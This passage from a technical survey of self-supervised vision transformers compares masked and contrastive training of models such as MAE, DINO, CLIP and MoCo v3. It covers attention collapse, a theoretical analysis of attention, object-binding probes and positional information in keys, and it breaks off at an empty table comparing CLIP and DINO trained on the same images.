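After fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, MAE's features closely resembled those of MoCo v3 before fine-tuning. Shekhar and colleagues found that the attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most beforehand, changed most. The late fully connected layers became less similar. Adding earlier layers to the probe no longer improved MAE's accuracy, and the images generated from its CLS vector now varied in which way the subject faced.

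Park and colleagues observed a related change in SimMIM, where fine-tuning made attention in the late layers depend much less on the query, bringing the model closer to MoCo v3. They also replaced some pretrained blocks with untrained ones before fine-tuning. Replacing early blocks hurt SimMIM more than it hurt MoCo v3, while replacing late blocks did SimMIM little harm. Each of these results comes from a single run.

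Fine-tuning adds class labels and strong augmentation at the same time, so neither study can show which of them makes the models more alike. The results do help explain the original puzzle. A masked model's early layers are useful as they are, and fine-tuning can change its late layers substantially in a short time, whereas a linear probe has to use those late layers unchanged.

### Mixing the two losses

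If contrastive training mainly improves the late layers and masked training the early ones, a combination might do both. Park and colleagues trained a ViT-B on the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimMIM}} .$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives pure SimMIM, and 1 gives pure MoCo. Mixed models outperformed both pure ones on ImageNet, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. With $\lambda=0.2$, the mixture scored 68.8% on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species, compared with 62.1% for SimMIM and 66.2% for MoCo. On ADE20K segmentation, it scored 42.2, compared with 35.4 for SimMIM and 39.7 for MoCo.

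Inside the mixed model, attention depended on the query in the early layers and collapsed in the late ones, even though the contrastive loss had only a fifth of the weight. High frequencies grew stronger in the early layers and weaker in the late ones. The split between early and late layers that Park and colleagues had inferred from separate models thus appeared within a single network. The cause of the gain in accuracy is less clear, because each training step computes two losses and so takes more computation than a step of SimMIM alone.

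iBOT also combines an image-level loss with a masked-patch loss, but Zhang and colleagues found less collapse in its late layers than in DINO's. Its masked-patch targets are a teacher's features instead of pixels, and the other half of its loss is self-distillation instead of MoCo's contrastive loss. Either difference, or the relative weight of the two terms, could determine how much local attention survives to the end of the network.

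## A theory of why contrastive attention becomes uniform

Measurements on trained models cannot fully explain why patches all over an image come to attend to the same places under a contrastive loss. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) address this with proofs. They simplify the transformer and the images enough to calculate where gradient descent ends up, then compare a masked loss with a contrastive one on almost the same artificial data.

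### The simplified images and network

An artificial image has $P$ patches and belongs to one of several clusters, which are like kinds of scene. Each cluster $k$ divides the grid of patches into areas. All patches in area $j$ have the same content $z_j v_{k,j}$, where the feature $v_{k,j}$ is a unit vector orthogonal to all other features, and the strength $z_j$ varies between images. The largest area is the global area, like a dog that fills much of the frame. The others are local areas, like some leaves in the background. "Local" refers only to size, since the patches in an area can be scattered.

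The network is a single attention layer with one head and no MLP. Training adjusts only one matrix, $Q$, which stands for the combined query and key matrices. $Q$ starts at zero, so every patch initially attends equally to all patches. Each position $p$ also has a fixed embedding $e_p$, at right angles to the features and to the other embeddings.

In the masked task, some patches are blank, and the network predicts each of them as the attention-weighted average of the image's contents. In the contrastive task, the network averages the outputs of all patches into one vector $F$. Two random maskings of an image, $X^+$ and $X^{++}$, serve as its two views, and the loss falls as the product $F(X^+)\cdot F(X^{++})$ grows relative to the products for other images.

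A blank patch has no content, so its query consists only of its position. Its attention score for a visible patch $q$ in area $j$ is

$$e_p^\top Q\,(z_j v_{k,j}+e_q) = z_j\,\Phi_{p\to v_{k,j}} + \Upsilon_{p\to q}, \qquad \Phi_{p\to v}=e_p^\top Q v, \quad \Upsilon_{p\to q}=e_p^\top Q e_q .$$

The feature-position correlation $\Phi$ measures how strongly position $p$ attends to given content, regardless of where it appears in the image. The position-position correlation $\Upsilon$ measures how strongly $p$ attends to another position, regardless of content. In the contrastive network, the attention scores contain only $\Phi$, which simplifies the proof.

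### The information gap and the two theorems

The global area has on the order of $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches and each local area on the order of $P^{\kappa_s}$, with $\kappa_c$ above one half and $\kappa_s$ at most one half. Huang and colleagues define the information gap as

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c).$$

For 196 patches, $\kappa_c=0.9$ and $\kappa_s=0.3$ give a global area of about 116 patches, local areas of about 5 patches each, and a gap of 0.5. With $\kappa_c=0.6$ and $\kappa_s=0.4$, the global area has about 24 patches, each local area has about 8, and the gap is −0.2. So when the gap is negative, the global area is still the largest, but the imbalance is milder.

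Both theorems hold for gaps from −0.5 to 1, except close to zero. Write $\mathrm{Attn}_{p\to j}$ for the total attention from patch $p$ to the visible patches of area $j$, with the global area as $j=1$. Under the masked loss, a hidden patch $p$ in any area $j$ ends with

$$\bigl(1-\mathrm{Attn}_{p\to j}\bigr)^2 \le O(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is as small as one likes, given enough training. The patch gives nearly all its attention to its own area, whether that area is global or local. Under the contrastive loss, every patch in the image ends, with high probability, with

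$$1-\mathrm{Attn}_{p\to 1} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(P)},$$

so nearly all attention goes to the global area, even from patches outside it and even when the imbalance is mild.

### An example with 16 patches

Suppose 12 patches show a dog, two show a ball and two show a leaf, all with strength 1. Each masking hides half of every area, leaving six dog patches, one ball patch and one leaf patch visible. The table gives the average squared error over the hidden patches and the product $F(X^+)\cdot F(X^{++})$ for four attention patterns.

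| Where the patches attend | Masked error | Similarity of the two views |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to all 16 patches | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| All to the visible dog patches | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All to the visible ball patch | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Each to its own area | 0 | 0.59 |

The masked error is zero only if each patch attends to its own area. The contrastive loss is lower if all patches attend to the same area, because mixing features gives a shorter average vector. Images from other clusters have zero similarity in every row because their features are at right angles to this cluster's features.

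Attending to the ball would lower the contrastive loss as much as attending to the dog does. The model ends up attending to the dog because of the gradients at the start of training.

### Which correlations grow first

At the start, a patch gives $6/16=0.375$ of its attention to the visible dog patches and $1/16=0.0625$ to the visible ball patch. The rest goes to blank patches and adds nothing. Write $A_1$ for attention to the global area and $A_n$ for attention to the patch's own area. For a hidden patch in a local area, the two correlations that matter change at rates of approximately

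$$\text{own area: } A_n(1-A_n)^2, \qquad \text{global area: } -A_1\bigl[A_1(1-A_1)+A_n(1-A_n)\bigr].$$

For a hidden ball patch these come to 0.055 and −0.110, so training at first mainly reduces the patch's attention to the dog, which would put the wrong content into its prediction. As $A_1$ shrinks, this reduction slows down, and the growth in attention to the ball becomes the larger change. This growth reinforces itself until nearly all the attention goes to the ball. A hidden dog patch needs only one phase, since its own area already receives the most attention.

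The gap $\Delta$ comes from comparing these two rates. In a large image, the rate for the global area starts at about $P^{-2(1-\kappa_c)}$ and the rate for the patch's own area at about $P^{-(1-\kappa_s)}$, so the ratio of the first to the second is about $P^{\Delta}$. If the gap is positive, the patch's attention first moves away from the global area, and if it is negative, attention to the patch's own area grows from the beginning.

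The position-position correlations stay close to zero throughout, because each depends on a single patch, while a feature-position correlation gets gradient from a whole area. Learning to attend to fixed positions would also work badly, because the same position belongs to different areas in different clusters and may be blank.

Under the contrastive loss, the correlation with the global feature initially grows in proportion to the product of the two views' attention to the global area. In the example, this product is $0.375^2=0.141$ for the dog and $0.0625^2=0.004$ for the ball. The dog has six times as many patches as the ball, but its product is 36 times as large. More attention to the ball would also take some away from the dog, which would lower the similarity.

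The rate does not depend on which area the patch itself is in, because the average vector $F$ does not preserve which patch contributed what. A ball patch therefore learns to attend to the dog just as a dog patch does. Once all patches do so, the network can tell the clusters apart. In this setting, that is enough to bring the contrastive loss within a tiny error of its minimum, so the loss does not require the network to learn the local features.

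### How much the proof explains about real models

The contrastive theorem assumes that the network compares vectors by their plain dot product, which favors longer vectors. CLIP instead scales its vectors to length 1. With that scaling, all four patterns in the example would have a similarity of exactly 1, so the loss would give no advantage to uniform attention. Training might still produce uniform attention, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

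The artificial data also makes local detail less useful than it is in photographs. Two images from the same cluster differ only in the strengths of their features and in added noise, so recognising the cluster is enough. But MoCo v3 has to distinguish each photograph from every other in the batch. If two show beagles, a ball or the type of lawn could help tell them apart.

Real augmentations may also make attention uniform in a way the theory doesn't cover. Random masking leaves the dog in the same place in both views, but a crop moves it, so a fixed position no longer corresponds to one area. The proof also leaves out depth, MLPs, multiple heads and colour changes. Its results describe what happens as the number of patches grows, and this limitation matters most when the imbalance is slight. At the smallest imbalance the assumptions allow, a 196-patch image would have global and local areas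 of about 14 patches each.

The masked theorem describes the attention of hidden patches, which MAE's encoder never receives, so the theorem applies more closely to MAE's decoder or SimMIM's encoder. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that attention depends more on the query in MAE's decoder than in the later layers of its encoder.

Huang and colleagues compared last-layer attention in four trained ViT-B/16 encoders, using 152 images. For each query patch, they took the coordinates of the ten patches that received the most attention and measured how much these coordinates differed between queries. Attention clearly varied more between queries in MAE than in MoCo v3, DINO or the supervised DeiT.

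The agreement supports the proof less than it appears to. In the simplified network, the output of every patch enters the average and so affects the loss. MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT compute their loss from the CLS token, so the attention of patch tokens in the last block doesn't affect the loss. If that attention is uniform, it must be a side effect of weights that serve other purposes. Earlier blocks would be a fairer test, because patch tokens there still influence the CLS token.

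The theorem doesn't cover DINO or DeiT either, since neither has a contrastive loss. Their low diversity suggests a broader cause, such as the whole-image target that Zhang and colleagues blame. The core of the argument may well extend to them, because one vector per image can be good enough without any record of where its content came from. CLIP is a harder case because its loss is contrastive, but a caption may mention the ball, which would reward attention to a small area. The check did not include CLIP.

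Several other predictions remain untested on real models. None of these studies has followed a local patch through training to see whether its attention first moves away from the main object, or varied the object's size to change the information gap. The prediction that position-position correlations stay near zero does not hold for real ViTs in general, since Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all six of their models. Neighbouring patches in photographs resemble each other whatever the scene, a regularity that the artificial images lack.

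### Other theories of masked training

An earlier account concentrates on what attention can compute. Cao, Xu and Clifton (2022), in *How to Understand Masked Autoencoders*, treat it as an integral over the image,

$$z(x) \approx \int \kappa(x,x')\,v(x')\,dx',$$

where the learned function $\kappa$ determines how much the content at $x'$ contributes at $x$. They conclude that MAE fills a hidden patch from the whole image and not just from its neighbours. But MoCo v3 uses the same attention, so this cannot explain why the two objectives lead to different patterns.

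Other theories drop attention altogether and ask why hiding the target helps. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, study a linear network that compresses each input to one number along a direction $r$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\rho$ the fraction hidden, the main reward for choosing $r$ is

$$\text{nothing hidden: } r^\top\Sigma r, \qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\,r^\top(\Sigma-\mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\,r .$$

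Subtracting the diagonal removes the reward for each input's own variance, because a hidden value cannot help predict itself, and leaves the reward for what different inputs share. When the data have one shared signal and noise of sufficiently uneven strength, masked training provably recovers part of the signal given enough examples, while reconstructing the full input misses it.

The same group found that drawing new masks during training, rather than keeping one fixed mask per image, improved a ViT-Base on ImageNet-100 when there were no random crops or flips. With those augmentations, the advantage was much smaller. A new crop changes what lies under a fixed mask, which has part of the same effect as drawing a new mask.

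In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) solve a similar linear model exactly. Masking adds a penalty for relying on pixels in the same patch. Hiding more patches, or using larger ones, makes the reconstruction depend more on distant pixels. This is consistent with MAE's fairly local attention, because the paper compares masked autoencoding with an ordinary autoencoder, which can copy each patch, rather than with a contrastive model.

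Masking more of an image makes the features more abstract only up to a point. *How Mask Matters* (2022) describes a trade-off. As more of two cars is hidden, the parts still visible, perhaps just their tyres, look more alike, but eventually too little is left to identify the class. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which abstract variables, such as the kind of object, generate more detailed ones and finally pixels. Under their assumptions, MAE recovers exactly the information that the visible and hidden parts share. If only part of an ear is hidden, the shared information may be the texture of the fur. If most of the head is hidden, it has to be something more general about the animal. But if only a scrap of fur is visible, it may again be mostly texture.

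To test this, they trained ViT-B models with different fractions of the image hidden. Shape bias is the tendency to classify by shape instead of texture. The last column gives average precision on object detection.

| Hidden | ImageNet linear probe (%) | Shape bias | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.45 | 0.135 | 30.47 |
| 25% | 53.58 | 0.255 | 32.38 |
| 50% | 60.07 | 0.246 | 34.87 |
| 75% | 67.41 | 0.256 | 39.72 |
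| 90% | 62.97 | 0.201 | 37.17 |

All three measures drop when masking rises from 75% to 90%, as the theory predicts. The 90% model is second best at both classification and detection, so the table doesn't support Kong and colleagues' stronger claim that 90% masking gives representations similar to those from 10%. The decline is also compatible with the linear result of Bisulco and colleagues, because a feature can draw on distant pixels and still describe something as simple as the overall brightness.

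## Probes for objects, parts and position in patch tokens

In the idealised masked task, each hidden patch learned to attend to its own area of the image. If real networks do something similar, a patch token could record which object it belongs to, although none of the training objectives uses object outlines as a target. Cognitive scientists call the grouping of features into whole objects "object binding". In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for this with a probe that takes two patch tokens from one image and predicts whether they lie on the same object.

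### A probe for pairs of patches

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two tokens. The two main forms of the probe are

$$\text{linear: } \sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b), \qquad \text{quadratic: } \sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability and $W$ is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

The linear probe is poorly suited to telling whether two patches belong to the same object, because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. If the patches of a cup score $s_1$ and those of a plate $s_2$, a mixed pair scores $s_1+s_2$. This is halfway between the matching pairs' totals, $2s_1$ and $2s_2$, so the mixed pair can't rank below both. The quadratic probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, much as an attention head does with queries and keys.

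Two further probes predict either the class of object or the individual object at each patch, then measure how well the predictions agree. On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was more accurate than all the others from the middle layers onwards. It beat a version that only compares each dimension with itself, so the signal is spread over combinations of dimensions. It also beat the class probe, which suggests that the tokens separate some objects of the same class.

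The pairs of patches come from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. In most pairs, the two patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Depth of best layer (0–1) | Best accuracy (%) | Gain over 72.6% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7 | 14.1 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5 | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2 | 17.6 |
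| DINOv2-giant | 0.77 | 88.8 | 16.2 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3 | 3.7 |

The probe makes 64% fewer errors than the baseline on DINOv2-Large, 42% fewer on the supervised model, 38% fewer on CLIP and 14% fewer on MAE. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire binding from particular training objectives rather than from the architecture.

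The paper attributes DINOv2's score to the loss that makes different views of an image agree, because the views usually contain the same objects. For supervised training, it notes that a class label usually names the dominant object. In CLIP, a phrase such as "the red car" could act as a shared label that draws the car's patches together. The paper doesn't explain MAE's low score.

They did not test these explanations. The explanations account for grouping by class better than for separating individual objects, since two red cars match the same label and the same phrase. The explanation for DINOv2 also leaves out its masked-patch loss, and the comparison does not include the original DINO, which lacks that loss.

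The models' inputs also differed. DINOv2 processed each 518-pixel image whole. To align the patch grids, Li and colleagues resized the other models' inputs, and they describe cutting CLIP's images into several 224-pixel crops. Patches in different crops can't exchange information, which may explain part of DINOv2's lead. Cropping is less likely to explain the gap between MAE and CLIP if both received crops.

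### Shuffling the object signal

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether DINOv2-Large uses what the probe found, Li and colleagues multiplied each token at layer 18 by the probe's matrix and treated the result as the token's "binding" part. They shuffled these parts among the patches of an image, then retrained linear segmentation heads on the altered tokens.

Semantic segmentation, which labels only the class at each place, fell from 44.1 to 39.2. Instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects, fell from 35.1 to 28.2. DINO's image-level loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. In a second edit, the researchers used the true object outlines to replace each patch's binding part with the average over its object. This raised instance segmentation from 35.1 to 37.0 and lowered semantic segmentation from 44.1 to 43.6. The instance gain is unsurprising because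 the edit gives the segmentation head part of the answer.

The shuffling shows that the later layers and the segmentation heads depend on whatever this component contains, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on object membership. The matrix multiplies the whole token, so the shuffled component may also contain information about class, colour or position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume binding can be cleanly separated from other features. Shuffling an unrelated component of the same size would show how much damage any such edit does. The experiment covers only DINOv2.

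Attention weights also suggest, though more weakly, that the model uses the object signal. In an image with two identical cars, the probe's scores in two middle layers correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20. The scores and weights therefore share at most about 4% of their variance.

### Individuals, classes and parts

Li and colleagues tested the limits of the signal with a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, middle layers by individual object and late layers by class. By the last layer, the probe often grouped the two identical cars together.

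They attribute this to a loss of position. At the start, only position can distinguish identical objects, because two patches with the same pixels and the same position code would have the same query, key and value, and therefore the same attention output. Consistent with this, a linear probe's error in predicting a patch's coordinates rose markedly at layer 21 of 24.

Even if two individuals' token vectors have become alike by a late layer, their patches can still attend to different regions in some attention heads. *Objects as Addresses* pasted identical copies of a zebra onto a background and found heads in the tenth of 12 layers, in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, where each copy's patches attended to a different region. When one copy moved, its region moved with it.

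Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a probe on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large recognised two objects as different 12 to 13 points less often if they belonged to the same class. Matching the pairs for distance or object size did not remove the gap. The gap was about 5 to 6 points when cosine similarity was used instead of the probe.

The probe's confidence also depends on distance. For two patches of one object that are $d$ patches apart, Singal fitted

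$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c .$$

On COCO photographs, the probability in DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. CLIP followed a similar curve, with a range $\lambda$ of 7.6 patches compared with 5.5 for DINOv3. In ADE20K, accuracy on same-object pairs dropped from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. A single accuracy score therefore hides how poorly the probe links patches within large objects. Some decay with distance is expected, since nearby patches have similar features and usually belong to the same object.

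The probe handled parts differently from separate objects, grouping a mug's handle with the rest of the mug as often as it grouped two patches within the mug. Walmer and colleagues' clustering showed that the tokens also contain information that distinguishes parts, but this probe identifies the whole object.

Binding can mean grouping patches, but it can also mean recording which features go together, for instance that the circle is blue and the square is red. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ViTs for this second kind of information in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. For scenes with several objects, the CLS token in the ViTs they tested contained less than half of it, while the patch tokens together contained nearly all of it.

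### Why MAE fails nearest-neighbour tests

Singal's probe also did badly on MAE, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a matching pair above a mixed one) of 0.54, against 0.85 for CLIP, though he tried only one layer and one probe per model. But *Objects as Addresses* compared individuals of the same category at matched distances, and MAE's attention sorted 81.2% of pairs correctly on PASCAL VOC. That was the best result of the eight models, just ahead of DINOv3 (81.0%) and DINOv2 (79.5%). MAE evidently separates objects somewhere in the network, so something else must explain its low probe scores.

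In *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024) used 72 labelled images to train two simple classifiers to name the content of single patches in Cityscapes street scenes. One copies the label of the most similar training patch, and the other is linear. The scores are mean intersection over union, with a maximum of 1.

| Model (Base size) | Nearest neighbour | Linear |
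|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| DINO | 0.345 | 0.383 |
| DINOv2 | 0.496 | 0.590 |
| SimMIM | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| MAE | 0.058 | 0.375 |
| MAE without 200 dimensions | 0.295 | not reported |

MAE nearly equals DINO with a linear classifier but fails almost completely with nearest neighbours. Vanyan and colleagues traced the failure to a few of the 768 dimensions, in which MAE's tokens vary far more than in the rest.

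Suppose a car patch and a road patch differ by 1 in a useful dimension, while a second dimension varies across all patches with a standard deviation of 10. The squared distance between two random patches in the second dimension is 200 on average, compared with 1 between the car and road patches in the useful dimension. A patch's nearest neighbour therefore depends almost entirely on the second dimension, whereas a linear classifier can give that dimension a small weight.

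Removing the ten dimensions with the highest variance raised MAE's nearest-neighbour score from 0.058 to 0.170, and removing 200 raised it to 0.295. Putting all dimensions on a common scale worked almost as well, so MAE's low score was due more to the scale of its dimensions than to missing information. Removing dimensions did not help the models trained without a pixel-reconstruction loss. MAE and DINO used the same training images, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

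The purpose of the 200 dimensions is less clear. They are nearly the same ones in street scenes, satellite images and ADE20K. They add almost nothing to predictions of how much road, building or vegetation the whole image contains. Setting them to zero raised the decoder's reconstruction error from 0.163 to 0.199, and Vanyan and colleagues conclude that they store pixel detail. But setting the 200 lowest-variance dimensions to zero raised the error to 1.173, so storing pixel detail hardly distinguishes the high-variance dimensions from the others.

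The same study tested whether tokens identify a particular object. It shifted, rotated, scaled, blurred or added noise to satellite images, then searched the originals for the most similar patch. DINO found the right patch most often, followed by MAE with the 200 dimensions removed, then DINOv2 and the supervised model. MAE with those dimensions included did far worse. Even when the added noise was slight, it found the right patch only 40 to 50% of the time, and most of its wrong matches were background patches.

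DINOv2's low ranking is surprising. The masked-patch loss is probably not the cause, because iBOT, which also uses one, did slightly better than DINO. When the experimenters removed the original image from the search, so that the best possible match was another object of the same type, DINOv2 came first. Its tokens seem to reflect an object's category more than the particular instance. In street videos, DINO and DINOv2 were best at finding the same object in a later frame, and more than 95% of DINOv2's wrong matches were in the right category.

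The uneven scales of MAE's token dimensions may also have lowered its binding-probe scores. Vanyan and colleagues report that normalising each dimension made MAE's linear score 2.5 times as high, whereas the quadratic probe of Li and colleagues divides its matrix by one constant and leaves the dimensions on their original scales. Singal's result also supports this explanation. Proximity alone is a strong cue when pairs are not matched for distance, so a probe that could read position from MAE's tokens should score well above 0.54. The tokens must contain position, because each block computes its keys from them and position dominates those keys in the later layers. Repeating the binding probe on normalised tokens would be a simple way to test the explanation.

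### Position in ten models

The evidence about MAE's keys comes from Yu and colleagues, who clustered the patch vectors of ten released models: the eight in the table of released models, DINOv2 with registers, and Mugs, a joint-embedding method that compares images at several levels of detail. They clustered the keys, queries, values and tokens of every layer separately, joining each layer's heads into one vector.

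K-means sorts patches from COCO-Stuff, a dataset with labels for objects and backgrounds, into 27 clusters shared by all images, as many as there are classes. One cluster should cover grass wherever it appears if the vectors represent content, but one might cover the bottom-left corner of every photograph if they represent position.

To measure this positional effect, let $P$ be a place in the frame and $C$ the cluster found there:

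$$\text{positional effect} = \frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}, \qquad I(P;C)=\sum_{p,c}\Pr(p,c)\,\log\frac{\Pr(p,c)}{\Pr(p)\Pr(c)} .$$

The score is the fraction of the uncertainty about a patch's cluster that is removed by knowing the patch's position. With two clusters of equal size, the score is 1 if one always fills the upper half of the frame and the other the lower half, and 0 if each is equally common everywhere. If the first covers 80% of the upper half and 20% of the lower, knowing the half reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the score is 0.28. Correct labels also score above 0 because some have typical positions, such as sky at the top, so Yu and colleagues use them as a reference.

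At the layer with the best segmentation, position dominated the keys of MAE, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3, with or without registers in the case of DINOv2. DINO's keys followed content much more closely. The course through the layers also differed:

| Model | Keys | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | positional in layers 2 and 3, then fading | much weaker effect than in keys |
| MAE | positional from about layer 5 | much weaker effect than in keys |
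| DINOv3 | positional in every layer | strong effect in the last layers |

The models differ in training data and position encoding, but five of them (MAE, iBOT, DINO, MoCo v3 and Mugs) were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Among these five, the masked and joint-embedding groups each include one model with sine-cosine encodings and at least one with learned encodings. DINO and iBOT are the closest match, but only iBOT has strongly positional keys. Only iBOT has the masked-patch loss, so that loss looks like the cause.

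The training objectives plausibly explain this. In masked prediction, a network can't predict a hidden patch without knowing where the patch is. Absolute position is little help in DINO's training, because the target stays the same when a crop moves the object. iBOT combines both objectives.

The pattern in DINOv3 is harder to explain, because DINOv3 was trained on over a thousand times as many images as iBOT and is the only one of the ten models with rotary encodings. Yu and colleagues expected these encodings to weaken the positional effect because they encode relative position. But each key's rotation still depends on its absolute position, and this dependence cancels only in the product with a query. If the clustering used keys after rotation, the encoding alone would produce some positional effect. That would not explain the effect in the last layers' tokens, because the rotation does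 not act on them directly.

### From positional keys to local attention

Across models and layers, the positional effect in keys and queries has a correlation of 0.70 with what Yu and colleagues call locality bias. They conclude that the positional effect causes the locality bias, because a layer computes its attention from its keys and queries.

The computation does run in that direction, but the conclusion needs two more steps. The first is to check in the attention maps that the attention is local, because the correlation does not establish this. Yu and colleagues quantify locality by the mutual information between query and key positions, essentially the measure that Park and colleagues used for attention collapse. A high score means only that different patches attend to different positions, near or far. The correlation therefore links positional keys only to attention that varies with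 the query.

Second, position can also direct attention to distant places, depending on how a head matches queries to keys. A patch can also attend to its neighbours because they look like it, without using position. DINOv3 fits the causal account imperfectly, since its keys are strongly positional throughout but its locality score is lower than DINOv2's with registers.

In one experiment, *Objects as Addresses* changes position and observes the effect. It first averages one DINOv2 head's keys at each grid position over many images, which leaves what is constant at that position. A quadratic function of row and column accounts for 91% of the variation in these averages. From this pattern, one can compute where each query would attend if keys contained only position.

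The experimenters then gave a patch on person A the positional part of a query from person B. In 215 scenes, the head's attention shifted from A towards B, while a change of the same size in other directions had little effect. The predicted shift explained 82% of the variation in the actual one. So position in queries and keys determines where this head attends. This doesn't imply that attention is local, because the patches of one person attend to a common region that may be some distance from the patch itself. A full decomposition of attention into content and position can separate the two more generally.

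The positional part of the query alone distinguished two individuals of the same category in 83% of COCO pairs for MAE, 81 to 82% for DINOv2 and DINOv3, 77% for CLIP, 64% for DINO and 61% for the supervised model. The models that Yu and colleagues found to have positional keys are therefore the ones in which position best distinguishes individuals. Position looks like contamination only if the aim is to group all members of a category, such as all zebras.

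### DINOv3-Large and DINOv3-Base

Yu and colleagues' own test has that aim, and in it the positional effect correlates negatively with segmentation quality (−0.59). Part of this correlation follows from the scoring. A cluster that covers the lower edge of every photograph can't match a content label, so any positional effect beyond that of the correct labels counts as error.

In DINOv3-Large, the clustering labeled the top of many images "ceiling" and the bottom "floor" regardless of what the photographs showed, and it merged areas along the sides into a third class. DINOv3-Base had a weaker version of the problem, only at the lower edge. The Large model also scored worse at segmentation, and Yu and colleagues suggest that its stronger positional effect is a major reason.

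The visible errors make this plausible, but the researchers say they can't separate it from other causes. Larger models may divide images into finer units than the 27 labels allow. For instance, iBOT-Large groups the heads of people and animals more consistently than iBOT-Base does, which is sensible but could still lower the score. DINOv3 had attributed the poor scaling to inconsistent patch features, the problem Gram anchoring is meant to reduce.

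DINOv2-Large has a similarly strong positional effect, while the version with registers largely lacks it but produces noisier segmentations. DINOv3-Large isn't worse at every task. When Yu and colleagues matched keypoints between images, its tokens scored 60.3%, against 57.9% for Base. Matching only requires the right point to be the most similar one in the second image, whereas clustering requires a class's tokens to fall in one region of the vector space across the whole dataset.

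### Are keys the most semantic vectors?

The keypoint test also bears on the common claim that keys in self-supervised ViTs carry strong semantic information. In 2021, Amir and colleagues found that DINO's keys matched corresponding points better than its tokens did, but their test covered only DINO and 360 image pairs. Yu and colleagues complain that later work, including a survey of image segmentation, generalized this finding to self-supervised ViTs.

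Their repetition gives these scores for the Base models on SPair-71k, in per cent, each at its best layer:

| Model | Keys | Values | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 27.62 | 27.36 | 31.03 |
| OpenCLIP | 33.05 | 34.46 | 35.57 |
| MoCo v3 | 31.85 | 30.05 | 34.22 |
| DINO | 34.89 | 32.54 | 35.54 |
| MAE | 26.60 | 32.16 | 19.48 |
| iBOT | 34.52 | 41.03 | 43.50 |
| DINOv2 | 44.63 | 56.92 | 57.28 |
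| DINOv3 | 39.16 | 57.34 | 57.87 |

Tokens beat keys by less than a point in DINO, so a smaller sample could easily have put keys ahead. The gap is nine points in iBOT and almost 19 in DINOv3, so choosing DINOv3's keys because they work well in DINO would discard much of the model's useful information. Object finders such as TokenCut reported better results with DINO's keys, but they group patches within a single image. That requires features that separate an object from its surroundings, whereas the clustering test requires features that are similar for the same class across different images.

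MAE is the exception, as its tokens do far worse than its keys or values. In MAE-Large, values reach 49.4% and tokens only 24.5%. The high-variance dimensions that Vanyan and colleagues found could be responsible, because a few large dimensions also dominate cosine similarity. A block computes values from tokens through a learned matrix, which can shrink those dimensions. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the choice of vector affects MAE's apparent quality more than the choice between MAE and DINO does.

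Yu and colleagues say that the fading of position in late layers is a second overgeneralised finding, and they cite Li and colleagues as an example. This criticism is less convincing, because Li and colleagues measured the fading in DINOv2-Large, which Yu and colleagues themselves count as a masked model. The two groups also measured different things. A rising error in a coordinate probe means that position has become harder to read from the tokens, while a positional cluster means that position affects the similarity between vectors more than content does. Both can be true of one network, particularly if one group looks at tokens and the other at keys.

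## Training experiments that isolate the objective

In most comparisons of released models, the objective and the training data change together, so testing more models doesn't separate their effects. In *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026), for example, image similarities from a second encoder improved CLIP's classifications, and the gain differed depending on whether that encoder was DINOv2 or MAE. The paper also tested the original DINO, which shares much of DINOv2's objective but was trained on about a hundredth as many images. DINO's result was close to MAE's, so the type of objective alone can't explain DINOv2's result.

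Researchers can train new models on the same images with the same architecture and change only the loss. The training conditions still don't match exactly, because CLIP needs captions and DINO needs several distorted views of each image.

### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP and a DINO model from scratch, each with a ViT-B/16. The models made 20 passes through the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of captioned web images, with the same optimiser and learning rate. Only CLIP received the captions. The table compares their linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, with that of the released models.

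| Dataset | Released CLIP | Released DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
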